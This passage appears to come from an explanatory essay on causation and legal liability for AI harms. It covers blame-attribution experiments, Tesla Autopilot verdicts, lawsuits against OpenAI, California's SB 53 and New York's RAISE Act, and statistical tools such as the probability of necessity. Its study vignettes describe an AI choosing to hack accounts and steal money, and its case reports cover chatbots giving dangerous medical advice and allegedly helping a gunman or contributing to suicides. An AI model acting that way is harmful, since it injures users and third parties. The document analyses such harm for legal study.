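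Four further studies varied the story. When the user specifically told the AI to hack the accounts, participants rated the user at 82 for causation and the AI at 62. They thought the losses were about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, so the but-for test can't explain the 20-point difference. The AI's rating was about the same whether it chose both the goal and the method or only the method. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people look for whoever acted with intention and freedom.

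Participants also gave humans higher causation ratings than AI in the same role. A human who ordered the hacking got 82, while an AI that gave a human the same order got 56. A human who carried out the order got 84, while an AI that carried it out got 62. One explanation is that people think a human can refuse an order more easily than an AI can.

When the story included the AI's developer, who had either ignored or skipped safety tests, the ratings for the user fell but those for the AI hardly changed. Describing the AI as two parts had a similar effect. In the version where the AI chose to hack the accounts, Carro and Lagnado split it into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user's rating for causation fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. Splitting the AI also changed the Shapley values in the tumour example, but those were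 shares of a fixed total, whereas participants here rated everyone separately and could have left the user's score unchanged. A company that describes its product as several components may therefore change how people judge its customers.

All five studies used British or American participants and variations on one fictional crime. In Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg's *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, 50 people watched 16 simulated car journeys in which a human and an AI shared the driving and arrived late, but did nothing illegal. The human knew about closed roads and the AI knew about traffic jams. Once on each journey, the AI asked who should drive the rest of the way, and the human decided.

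The journeys came in pairs that differed only in the traffic on a road not taken. In one journey of each pair, the other decision would have got the car there on time. Participants gave the human about 6.5 more points of responsibility out of 100 for those journeys, but the interval (−0.75 to 13.8) included zero. Average ratings of the human's responsibility had a correlation of 0.83 with a model based on what would have happened and how surprising the other decision would have been, compared with only 0.38 for the length of time the human had driven.

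For the AI, the pattern reversed. Its ratings correlated more strongly with its driving time (0.96) than with the counterfactual model (0.64), though they didn't vary much between journeys. So participants seem to have judged the human largely by the alternatives and the AI by how much of the work it did, which is the tendency Qi and colleagues criticise in the Shapley value. But these are averages, and participants differed widely. The simple model based on driving time was the best fit for 21 of the 50 participants' judgments of the human, and the full counterfactual model was the best fit for only 3.

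People may also blame an AI that can't be held accountable for anything. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented accidents involving AI. Their answers give some support to Malle's theory, which predicts who gets more blame much better than it predicts how much. In 84% of comparisons between parties that had unintentionally contributed to the harm, participants assigned at least as much fault to the party with more of an obligation or ability to prevent it. But when two parties had the same obligations and abilities, their shares of fault were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time.

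The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Of the 190 whose answers passed a check, 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had started with identical answers about a leaked manuscript did this in different ways:

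| Division of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The remaining juror, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Moving all of the AI's fault to the company treats the AI as the company's responsibility. In 71 of the 97 cases where jurors had blamed the AI, they moved noticeably less than all of its fault to the company and increased the victim's or the user's share. Many of these jurors may have kept everyone else's shares in proportion, as in the table's third row. Allowing for that leaves 26 of 95 cases. Some of those may reflect ordinary inconsistency, because no group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list. But where a victim's own fault reduces the compensation, a juror who raises the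 victim's share from 10% to 25% takes away another 15% of the damages, although the victim has done nothing differently.

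## What courts remove when they test for causation

Before jurors can divide the fault for a harm, the person suing has to show that the defendant caused it. American courts test for causation in two stages, which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington set out in *Djemil v. Tesla, Inc* (2023). Factual cause means that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's act. Legal cause is a matter of policy and limits how far the consequences of that act should extend. Many courts call legal cause "proximate cause". The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors whose summaries of the law many courts follow, calls it "scope of liability" in its Restatement (Third) of Torts.

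To test for factual cause in a negligence case, a court removes the defendant's careless conduct, not the defendant, and imagines proper conduct in its place. Robertson (2009) breaks this into four steps. The court identifies the injury, identifies the allegedly negligent conduct, imagines that conduct corrected just enough to stop being negligent (with everything else unchanged), and decides whether the injury would probably still have happened.

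*Perkins v. Texas & New Orleans Railroad* (1962) shows that the result can depend on what a court removes. A freight train travelling at 37 miles an hour, where the limit was 25, hit a car at a crossing in Louisiana and killed a passenger. The passenger would have lived without the train, but running a train wasn't negligent, so the court imagined the same train at 25 miles an hour. The railway won because the crew could not have stopped in time at that speed either, and there was no adequate proof that the car would have got across.

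The but-for test in a structural causal model allows any alternative value *x*′ for the defendant's conduct. Negligence law allows only the smallest correction that would have made the conduct proper. In the railway case, the court had to compare the train's actual speed with 25 miles an hour, not 10.

Courts test for causation by removing the negligence and leaving the AI system in place, which can help or hurt the system's maker. Suppose a vendor carelessly skips an update to a hospital's radiology tool, and the tool misses a tumour that the updated version would have found. An unaided radiologist would have missed it too, so the patient is no worse off than if the tool had never existed. The vendor's negligence is still a factual cause of the missed diagnosis, because the court compares the tool with an updated version. At this stage, it doesn't matter that the tool finds ten more tumours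 in every hundred than the radiologist would alone.

### A safer Autopilot

When a product injures someone, courts often compare it with a safer design. Under the Restatement's volume on product liability, a plaintiff alleging a bad design must show that a reasonable alternative existed. Florida doesn't require this, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) explained in *Benavides v. Tesla*. A plaintiff there can instead show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. But the plaintiff must still prove that the defect caused the injury, and the experts in *Benavides* did so by describing safer versions of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

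In 2019, George McGee's Tesla went through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 miles an hour with Autopilot in use. McGee had been reaching for his phone. The car hit a parked vehicle, killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend. The plaintiffs' experts proposed several changes, and Tesla disputed each of them.

| Change to Autopilot | How it could have prevented the crash | Tesla's reply |
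|---|---|---|
| Lock the driver out for a week after three warnings in one drive | McGee behaves better to avoid a lockout, or is locked out that day | Earlier lockouts would have changed the timing of later ones |
| Switch off on roads it wasn't designed for | McGee drives himself and probably pays more attention | Nobody can know what he would have done |
| Warn or brake once the car detects an obstacle | McGee or the car stops, or at least slows down | The system wasn't designed to do this, and McGee was pressing the accelerator |

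All three changes leave Tesla, the car and McGee in place. The lockout and the road limits work mainly by changing what McGee does, so Robertson's rule against other changes can't require everyone else to behave exactly as before. The court corrects one thing and lets the driver react, just as we let the clinician on the invented ward react to a different dose.

Some of the evidence about McGee's reactions came from the car's records. He used Autopilot for 84% to 91% of his driving time, and when it locked him out for the rest of a drive, he typically pulled over and had it running again in two and a half minutes. One expert inferred that he would have gone to some trouble to avoid losing it for a week. The court added that if the threat of a week's lockout didn't change his behaviour, he would have been much more likely to be locked out on the day of the crash. Even then, a lockout that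 day wasn't certain, since an earlier one could have ended the day before. The court didn't require certainty and left the question to the jury.

Another of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted with or without Autopilot. This seriously weakens any argument that he would have driven more carefully by himself. It weakens the claim about automatic braking much less, because automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's attention.

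The jury found Tesla partly responsible in August 2025, and the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief urging the appeal court to throw out the verdict (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026).

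### Three alternatives to a chatbot's answer

In a hypothetical case, a man asks a company's chatbot whether he can take two medicines together. It wrongly says yes, and he takes both and ends up in hospital. Whether the company caused his hospitalization depends on what we imagine in place of the answer he got.

| World compared with the actual one | What the man does | Does he fall ill? | Factual cause? |
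|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | Takes both medicines without asking anyone | Yes | No |
| The same chatbot with a working check for dangerous combinations | Reads the warning and phones a pharmacist | No | Yes |
| Another company's chatbot | Gets the same wrong answer | Yes | No |

If the company was negligent because it left out the check, the court should ask what would have happened if the chatbot had included it. It doesn't matter that the man would have taken both medicines if chatbots didn't exist, because nobody claims that offering a chatbot was negligent. The company also can't defend itself just by showing that its rivals are equally careless.

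The defendant can still argue that the man might have ignored the warning, or kept asking other chatbots until one said yes. The rival's chatbot then becomes relevant again, as part of how he would have responded to the warning.

The comparison depends on what the company is accused of. If a plaintiff claims that the company should never have let children use its product, the court has to consider what the child would have done after being turned away, which might well be to open a rival's app. Causation is often easier to prove when the claim is that the company should have had a working safeguard, because in that comparison the child stays in a conversation that the company controls.

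Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore have a reason to allege several failures at once. In *Benavides*, the expert maintained that any one of several changes would have prevented the crash. If jurors doubt that a lockout would have worked, they may still accept that the car should have braked.

### Two fires and a substantial factor

The but-for test fails in court for the same reason it failed with the two alarms. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), the plaintiff blamed a fire started by a railway engine for damage to his property. That fire may have merged with another before it reached him. If either fire alone would have burned everything, neither is a but-for cause, and whoever started one could escape liability by pointing to the other. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in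 causing the damage.

This became the substantial-factor test. It gives a sensible result for the fires, but it doesn't explain what makes a factor substantial, and courts have since used the phrase for other purposes. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs had to show both that the injury would not have happened but for the defect and that the defect was a substantial factor.

Texas courts use the phrase "substantial factor" to exclude causes. In one case, a driver lost control, crossed a 42-foot median and hit a lorry belonging to Werner, a haulage company. Jurors put most of the fault on Werner and awarded nearly $90 million. Product Law Perspective reports that the Texas Supreme Court reversed the award because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the lorry driver's negligence was a substantial factor. ConstructionRisk's *Defendant's Negligence Must Be Substantial Factor in Causing Injury* (2025)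 explains that, under that ruling, negligence that merely creates the condition for a harm isn't enough.

A condition without which the harm would have been impossible is a but-for cause. The Minnesota court used the idea of a substantial factor to include a cause that failed the but-for test, while the Texas court used it to exclude one that might have passed. An AI company would prefer the Texas version because it could argue that its chatbot only provided information and that the user did the rest.

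The American Law Institute dropped the phrase "substantial factor" from the Restatement (Third) of Torts. Section 26 uses the but-for test, and section 27 adds a rule for cases such as merged fires. If each of several acts would have been enough by itself to cause the harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause.

### The NESS test, step by step

The law professor Richard Wright proposed a more general answer in 1985, building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". To apply it:

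1. List the conditions that actually existed.
2. Pick some of them that were together sufficient for the outcome.
3. Take out the suspected cause. If the remaining conditions in the set are no longer sufficient, it was a cause.

For the merged fires, we choose a set of conditions containing the railway's fire, the dry ground and the house in its path, but not the other fire. These conditions are sufficient to burn the house down. If we remove the railway's fire from the set, the house doesn't burn, so the railway's fire is a cause. The other fire is also a cause, by the same reasoning applied to a set that contains it instead of the railway's fire.

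The test also works when no single contribution is enough. In an example from the Restatement, Able, Baker and Charlie separately lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain road. Any two of them are heavy enough to push it over, but one alone isn't. The car would have gone over without Able, because Baker and Charlie were there, and the same is true for each of the others. Under NESS, we leave Charlie out of the set and keep Able, Baker and the car's position. That set is sufficient, but not if we remove Able, so Able is a cause. The same reasoning makes Baker and Charlie causes. It would also apply to three companies whose software agents overloaded a hospital's server, if any two of the agents would have been enough.

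The test handles preemption by requiring that every condition in the set actually existed. The AI controller stopped the infusion pump half a second before the nurse pressed the button, and the press could have stopped the pump only if it had still been running. It wasn't, so the nurse's press is not a necessary part of any sufficient set of actual conditions.

The same restriction matters for the man with the two medicines. Suppose that a warning would have sent him to a rival's chatbot, which would have given him the same wrong answer. The company's missing check then fails the but-for test. But the rival's answer never existed, so it can't be in the set, which contains a wrong answer, the lack of a warning, a man who believed the answer and two medicines that don't mix. Without the lack of a warning, that set would no longer lead to the hospital, so the company's failure is a cause under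 NESS. The rival's chatbot might still affect how much the company should pay.

Critics object that the test can be circular. To know that the pump had already stopped, we had to know what stopped it, which is what we were trying to find out. Wright replies by appealing to general causal laws, which describe the steps by which a button press stops a pump and can be checked in other cases. This works well for pumps and fires, but it is harder to apply to a person's decision after a long conversation with a chatbot, because no known law specifies which messages are sufficient to change someone's mind.

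A court applying NESS must still identify the wrongful conduct. The train's presence in *Perkins* was necessary for the collision, but Wright would require the *negligent* part of the conduct, the extra 12 miles an hour, to be the necessary element.

### Harm outside the risk

An injury has many factual causes, so courts need a way to limit which ones create liability. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), a tram was speeding when a tree fell on it. At the legal speed, the tram would have been somewhere else when the tree fell, so the speeding passes the but-for test. The court held that the speeding put the tram under the tree only by chance, because a slower tram could just as easily have been there.

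Under section 29 of the Restatement (Third), defendants are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. In one of its examples, an adult gives a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. Giving the child the gun was negligent because the child might shoot someone. The broken toe didn't result from that risk, so the adult isn't liable for it.

Foreseeability limits the harms for which a company is liable. A company that skips tests for dangerous medical advice should foresee that somebody will follow the advice and fall ill. If a user instead trips over a cable while reading the advice, the company's negligence may be a but-for cause of the fall, but the company shouldn't have to pay for it.

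The hardest cases involve another person's decision. Some older writers favoured firm rules about who comes next in the causal chain. *Proximate Cause Explained* describes the legal scholar Joseph Beale's rule that someone who lets go of an explosive stops being responsible once it reaches an adult, even if a child later gets hold of it. A court that adopted Beale's test held a criminal gun seller financially responsible, although Beale's own application of the test supported the opposite result.

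Under the Restatement (Third), another person's act doesn't break the chain of causation if the resulting harm was among the risks that made the defendant's conduct negligent. A security firm that leaves a warehouse unlocked can't avoid liability by blaming the burglar, since burglars are the reason for locking it. Deliberate crimes are usually harder to foresee than carelessness, and courts are more willing to treat them as breaking the chain.

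McGee was careless in a predictable way. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot encouraged drivers to stop paying attention, and the court found enough evidence for a jury to agree. It also noted that an injury can have several proximate causes, so McGee's admission that he had driven badly didn't clear Tesla.

### The suits against OpenAI

The April 2025 shooting at Florida State University raises the problem of a deliberate crime. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. The company argues that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plan and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the two sides have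 also argued about free speech. A survivor filed a separate suit in August 2026, as Cross (2026) reported in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*.

OpenAI's argument that it could not have known concerns foreseeability. Its argument about warnings also concerns factual cause, because a warning helps only if somebody acts on it in time. The plaintiffs' best counterfactual depends on what they say OpenAI should have done. If ChatGPT should have refused to answer, they need to show that the gunman would not have found the same help elsewhere or gone ahead without it. If OpenAI should have contacted the police, he could not have avoided the effect of that report by switching to another chatbot, but the plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI had a duty to contact the police and that the police would probably have stopped him.

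In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. OpenAI denied in its answer that November that ChatGPT caused his death. It also argued that he had misused the product. That argument, if accepted, could reduce or remove OpenAI's liability even if the chatbot was a factual cause.

Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. It expects them to join the coordinated *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* in San Francisco. The complaint about the 15-year-old alleges both that ChatGPT's safeguards were inadequate and that young people aren't equipped to handle it at all. The first allegation calls for a comparison with the same conversations under better safeguards, and the second with what would have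 happened if the boy couldn't use ChatGPT, which depends partly on his other options.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, also sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts are due to consider many of the same claims. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents, while its products were harmful. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

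For the claim about misleading statements, the comparison is with a world in which the company told the truth. ChatGPT is as safe or dangerous in that world as in ours, and only parents' knowledge of it differs. Some parents, but not all, would have kept their children away from it. The states may not have to establish how many, because consumer-protection laws often let an attorney general seek penalties for a deceptive statement without proving that it injured anyone. A family suing over a particular death, however, must connect the wrongful conduct to that death.

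### A driver's foot on the accelerator

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software was on, as Condon (2026) reported in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room*. Preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) partly support his account. He had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more advanced system than the one in McGee's car. But he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and the car was going more than 70 miles an hour in a 30-mile-an-hour zone when it crashed.

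Some news reports took this finding to mean that the software wasn't to blame. They may be right, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the finding doesn't settle the legal question. According to Tesla, McGee was also pressing the accelerator, and the jury still found the company partly responsible. The legal outcome depends on what a plaintiff says Tesla should have done differently.

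A plaintiff could argue that the software steered badly, but better steering might have made little difference with the accelerator fully pressed. Another argument is that the car should refuse full power on a short street that ends in a row of houses. Refusing full power could well have prevented the crash, but this argument is about how the car responds to its pedal, and a plaintiff could make it about a car with no self-driving software. A plaintiff might also argue that supervising the software had made the driver more likely to confuse the pedals, which would need evidence about why he pressed the accelerator.

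Tesla already faces a suit over the crash, according to Transport Topics. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, is investigating separately. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, according to *NTSB confirms Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving* in Covering Katy. A conviction would not by itself clear Tesla, because an injury can have more than one cause.

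### Statutes that name the substitute

Courts make this comparison after something has gone wrong, but California wrote one in advance into SB 53, its 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. SB 53 requires large developers to publish plans for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) excludes risks from information that anyone can get in a substantially similar form without the model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists this exclusion among the changes lawmakers made to answer the bill's opponents.

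The substitute has to come from "a source other than a foundation model", which is the law's term for a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. So a developer can't rely on the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The comparison is with a world that has no foundation models at all, as in the broadest counterfactuals in this subject. Otherwise, several companies with equally dangerous models could each claim the exclusion by citing the others' models.

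| Where else the information is available (invented cases) | Does the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|
| On a public website, in much the same form | Yes |
| Only from a rival's foundation model | No |
| Scattered across many papers, which the model combines into a working plan | Probably not, because the form is different |

Information scattered across papers is likely to cause the most argument. A capable model adds more by choosing among public facts, putting them in order and correcting a user's mistakes than by knowing secret ones. How much the exclusion covers depends on how close a match "substantially similar" requires.

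New York began with a different approach. The original version of its RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dealt directly with people who use a model to do harm. It attributed such harm to the developer only if all of these were true:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about.
- The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
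- A different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

This puts most of the law of causation into one sentence, including the step of replacing the developer's conduct with something safer. It contained no exclusion for public information. A developer could still have argued that a would-be attacker had other sources, but only with respect to the particular harm.

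Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the old article, including the test for harm by other people, and adopts California's exclusion almost word for word. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody or something else was responsible. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

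The exclusion depends on whether the information was available, not on whether the person would have found it. Suppose a chatbot gives someone instructions that also appear on an obscure public web page they would never have found, and they use the instructions to hurt people. The chatbot's answer passes the but-for test, yet the risk falls outside the statute's definition. The exclusion affects what the developer has to plan for and report to the state, but it doesn't decide whether the victims can recover damages, because the RAISE Act gives them no right to sue and leaves their claims under other laws unchanged.

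## Proof and division of damages when the counterfactual is uncertain

In most civil cases, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant's wrongdoing more likely than not caused the injury. Sometimes nobody can work out what would have happened to the plaintiff without the AI system, and the best evidence is how often the same injury happens to people with and without it. A court then has to use those two rates to estimate the probability that the system caused this plaintiff's injury, and the rates are often consistent with a wide range of probabilities.

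Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the number the court needs. If *X* is use of the system and *Y* is the injury, the probability of necessity is

PN = P(*Y*<sub>x′</sub> = false | *X* = true, *Y* = true)

where *Y*<sub>x′</sub> is whether the injury would have happened without the system. PN is therefore the probability that someone who used the system and got hurt would otherwise have been fine.

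### One extra injury in a thousand

Suppose that 3 of every 1,000 users of an AI system suffer a certain injury, compared with 2 of every 1,000 comparable non-users. "Comparable" means that the users would also have had 2 injuries per 1,000 without the system, which random assignment would ensure on average. With *p*<sub>1</sub> as the rate among users and *p*<sub>0</sub> as the rate among non-users, Tian and Pearl prove that

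max{0, *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>} / *p*<sub>1</sub> ≤ PN ≤ min{*p*<sub>1</sub>, 1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>} / *p*<sub>1</sub>

The lower bound here is (0.003 − 0.002) / 0.003, or one third, and the upper bound is 1. As with the radiologist's tumours, the range is this wide because the system may cause some injuries and prevent others. In all three rows below, there are 3 injuries per 1,000 people with the system and 2 without it.

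| Injuries the system prevents | Injuries that happen either way | Injuries the system causes | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

If the system never prevents the injury, PN is exactly one third. Epidemiologists often make this "no prevention" assumption, which may be reasonable for a poison but is much less plausible for a chatbot that gives some people dangerous medical advice and persuades others to see a doctor in time. If the two rates stay the same, the more injuries the system prevents, the more likely it is to have caused any given injury. A plaintiff could therefore use the vendor's own evidence that the system prevents injuries to argue that it caused theirs.

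The bounds are also calculated as if the rates were known exactly. If the rates came from only 1,000 people in each group, the users' rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the non-users' rate to nine times that rate. With a million people in each group, the range would narrow to between 1.4 and 1.6 times the non-users' rate. PN could still be anywhere from about a third to 1, because more data of the same kind doesn't show how many injuries the system prevents.

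Trial data combined with data on patients who chose their own treatment can establish the probability of necessity (PN), which here is the probability that someone who took a drug and died would have lived without it. In Tian and Pearl's hypothetical lawsuit, a man has died after choosing to take a drug. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 without it, so the manufacturer says the drug raises the death rate only slightly. If the drug never prevents a death, the trial alone gives a PN of 2/16, or 12.5%. But among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if none of them had taken it. The non-users account for all 28 of those deaths, so both of the users who died would have lived without the drug, and PN is 1.

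Tian and Pearl acknowledge that they contrived the numbers. The result is also sensitive to small changes in them. If 15 patients per 1,000 had died without the drug in the trial, we would expect 30 deaths among the 2,000, two of them among the users. Those could be the same two people who died, or two others whom the drug saved, so PN could be anything from 0 to 1. But the method could suit AI companies, which can run trials and also have records of who chose to use a product. An average from a trial may reveal little about the people who sought the product out.

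*Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the bounds from yes-or-no outcomes to ordered ones, such as no injury, a minor injury and a fatal injury.

### The rule that risk must double

Divide the users' injury rate by the non-users' rate and the result is the relative risk, RR. If the system never prevents the injury,

PN = 1 − 1/RR

This is above one half when RR is above 2, so many American courts have asked whether the exposure at least doubled the risk. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer* lists an early example, *Cook v. United States* (1982), about people who developed a nerve disorder after a swine flu vaccination. The court reasoned that if vaccination had more than doubled the risk, a vaccinated person's case was probably due to the vaccine. The list also includes a 1999 appeal decision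 on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident that rejected a trial court's "doubling dose" analysis.

The rule is a conservative way to prove causation. If the groups are comparable, a relative risk above 2 guarantees that PN is above one half, whether or not the system prevents some injuries. But a relative risk of 2 or less doesn't rule out a PN above one half. In the example above, the relative risk is 1.5, and PN could still be as high as 1.

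The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raise a further objection, which applies even if the system never prevents an injury. Comparing rates counts people who would otherwise have escaped the injury, but it can miss people who would otherwise have suffered it later. Say 20 of 1,000 people would have a breakdown within ten years without a companion chatbot, and 22 would with one. The relative risk is 1.1, which gives a PN of 9%. But the chatbot might also bring each of the other 20 breakdowns forward by two years. It would then have contributed to all 22, and a count taken after ten years wouldn't show it.

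The 9% correctly estimates the chance that a user would otherwise have got through the ten years without a breakdown, but not the chance that the breakdown would have come when it did. A court concerned with timing could award damages for the two years the user lost. Recording when each breakdown happens helps, but it may not show whether the chatbot brought many breakdowns forward a little or a few forward a lot.

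Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, calls such objections speculative and says the plaintiff must prove them, if necessary by studying the relevant subgroup. That is a fair point about the burden of proof. But a court that treats a relative risk below 2 as evidence that the product *didn't* cause the injury is making the mistake Greenland and Robins describe.

Subgroups can also change the answer. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) explains that the strength of a cause depends on how common its partner causes are. Suppose the AI system in the first example harms only patients with kidney disease, who make up a tenth of its users, and that all users would have the same risk without it.

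| Users | Injuries per 1,000 with the system | Injuries per 1,000 without it | PN, if there is no prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| With kidney disease | 12 | 2 | 83% |
| Without kidney disease | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| Everyone | 3 | 2 | 33% |

A patient with kidney disease easily passes the doubling test, while other patients fall far short of it. The overall figure also depends on who uses the system. In a hospital where 40% of patients have kidney disease, the same system would cause 4 extra injuries per 1,000 and triple the risk. A vendor's overall relative risk is therefore weak evidence about either kind of patient.

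For a negligence claim, the comparison group should be people who used a version of the system without the carelessness, because that is the alternative the court imagines. Non-users are often easier to find, but comparing users with them measures the effect of the whole product.

Even with perfect data, an all-or-nothing rule can make total damages too low or too high. A company whose system raises the risk of injury from 2 to 3 per 1,000 would win every case, although the system caused at least a third of the injuries. If the system raised the risk from 2 to 5 per 1,000, the company would lose every case and pay for all five injuries, although the system may have caused only three.

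### Paying for a lost chance

Some courts depart from the all-or-nothing rule and award partial damages when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts treated the lost chance as an injury in its own right and set damages at the full value of the life multiplied by the chance that the doctor's negligence took away. England's highest court narrowly rejected this approach in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a doctor had mistaken a cancerous lump for a harmless one and the delay had reduced the patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The patient probably would not have been cured even with prompt treatment, so he got nothing for the lost chance.

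Suppose a vendor's careless update makes a radiology tool miss a tumour, the delay reduces the patient's chance of survival from 40% to 25%, and the patient dies. Under the usual rule the family loses, because the patient would probably have died even without the delay. If full damages for the death were $1 million, a court that compensates for the lost 15 percentage points would award $150,000.

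The probability of necessity (PN) is slightly higher. Of 100 such patients, 75 die, and 15 of those would have lived without the delay, so PN is 15/75, or 20%. Paying each of the 75 families 15% of the full value would total $11.25 million, but the delay caused 15 deaths, a loss of $15 million. Payments would match that loss if each family received 20% of the full value, or if the 25 survivors could also claim 15% for the chance they lost.

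Medical AI fits this approach well when there are good survival statistics for each stage of a disease. But the Massachusetts court limited its ruling to medical malpractice, which might not cover a software vendor. No comparable statistics exist for people who spend months talking to a chatbot, so any estimate of one person's lost chance would be mostly guesswork.

### Paying by market share

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff blamed DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage, for a tumour that appeared many years later. Many companies had made DES to the same formula, and she couldn't find out whose pills her mother had taken. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills.

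Over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm it caused. This depends on the pills being equally dangerous, which AI models generally are not. Here are three invented chatbot companies:

| Company | Share of all chats | Harmful answers per million chats | Share of all harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 12.5% |
| B | 30% | 5 | 37.5% |
| C | 20% | 10 | 50% |

If courts divided the damages by market share, company A would pay half, which is four times its share of the harm, and company C would save money by being careless.

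The rule fits best when several companies run the same openly available model with the same safeguards and the victim can't tell which of them supplied the answer. Chatbot users normally know which product they used, and the company often has a record of the conversation. People harmed by someone else's use of AI, such as the target of a fake video, more often can't identify the model. But whoever made the video may have picked a model because it had few safeguards, so market share would be a poor guide to which model was used. Nobody has reliable sales figures for models that people can copy freely, either.

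New York's highest court went further than California's in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). A company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy had to pay its share of the damages even if it could prove that the plaintiff's mother hadn't taken its pills. This rule makes companies pay for the risk they created, regardless of whom it harmed.

### Paying for an increase in risk

*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) concerned English workers who had breathed asbestos dust at more than one job and then developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Scientists couldn't show which employer's dust had started the cancer, so every employer could say that the dust responsible was probably somebody else's. The House of Lords held that an employer was liable if its negligence had materially increased the risk.

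The court later held that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created, but Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma, so a victim can recover full damages from any one of them. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), a factory's negligence had raised a woman's exposure to asbestos by 18% above the level already in the air where she lived. If her risk rose by the same proportion, PN would be about 15%, assuming the exposure never prevented the disease. Her claim would have failed the doubling test, but it succeeded under *Fairchild*.

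The closest parallel in AI might be a case where several companies' chatbots encouraged one person's delusion over the same few months. The chatbots pose a similar hazard, and it may be impossible to show which conversations mattered. But English courts have kept the exception narrow, and most disputes about AI involve competing causes of different kinds. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), a premature baby became blind after doctors gave him too much oxygen, but four other conditions could also have blinded him. The House of Lords refused to infer that the oxygen was responsible. If a patient's decline might be due to an AI's bad advice, the disease itself or a nurse's mistake, the case looks more like *Wilsher* than like the asbestos workers' cases.

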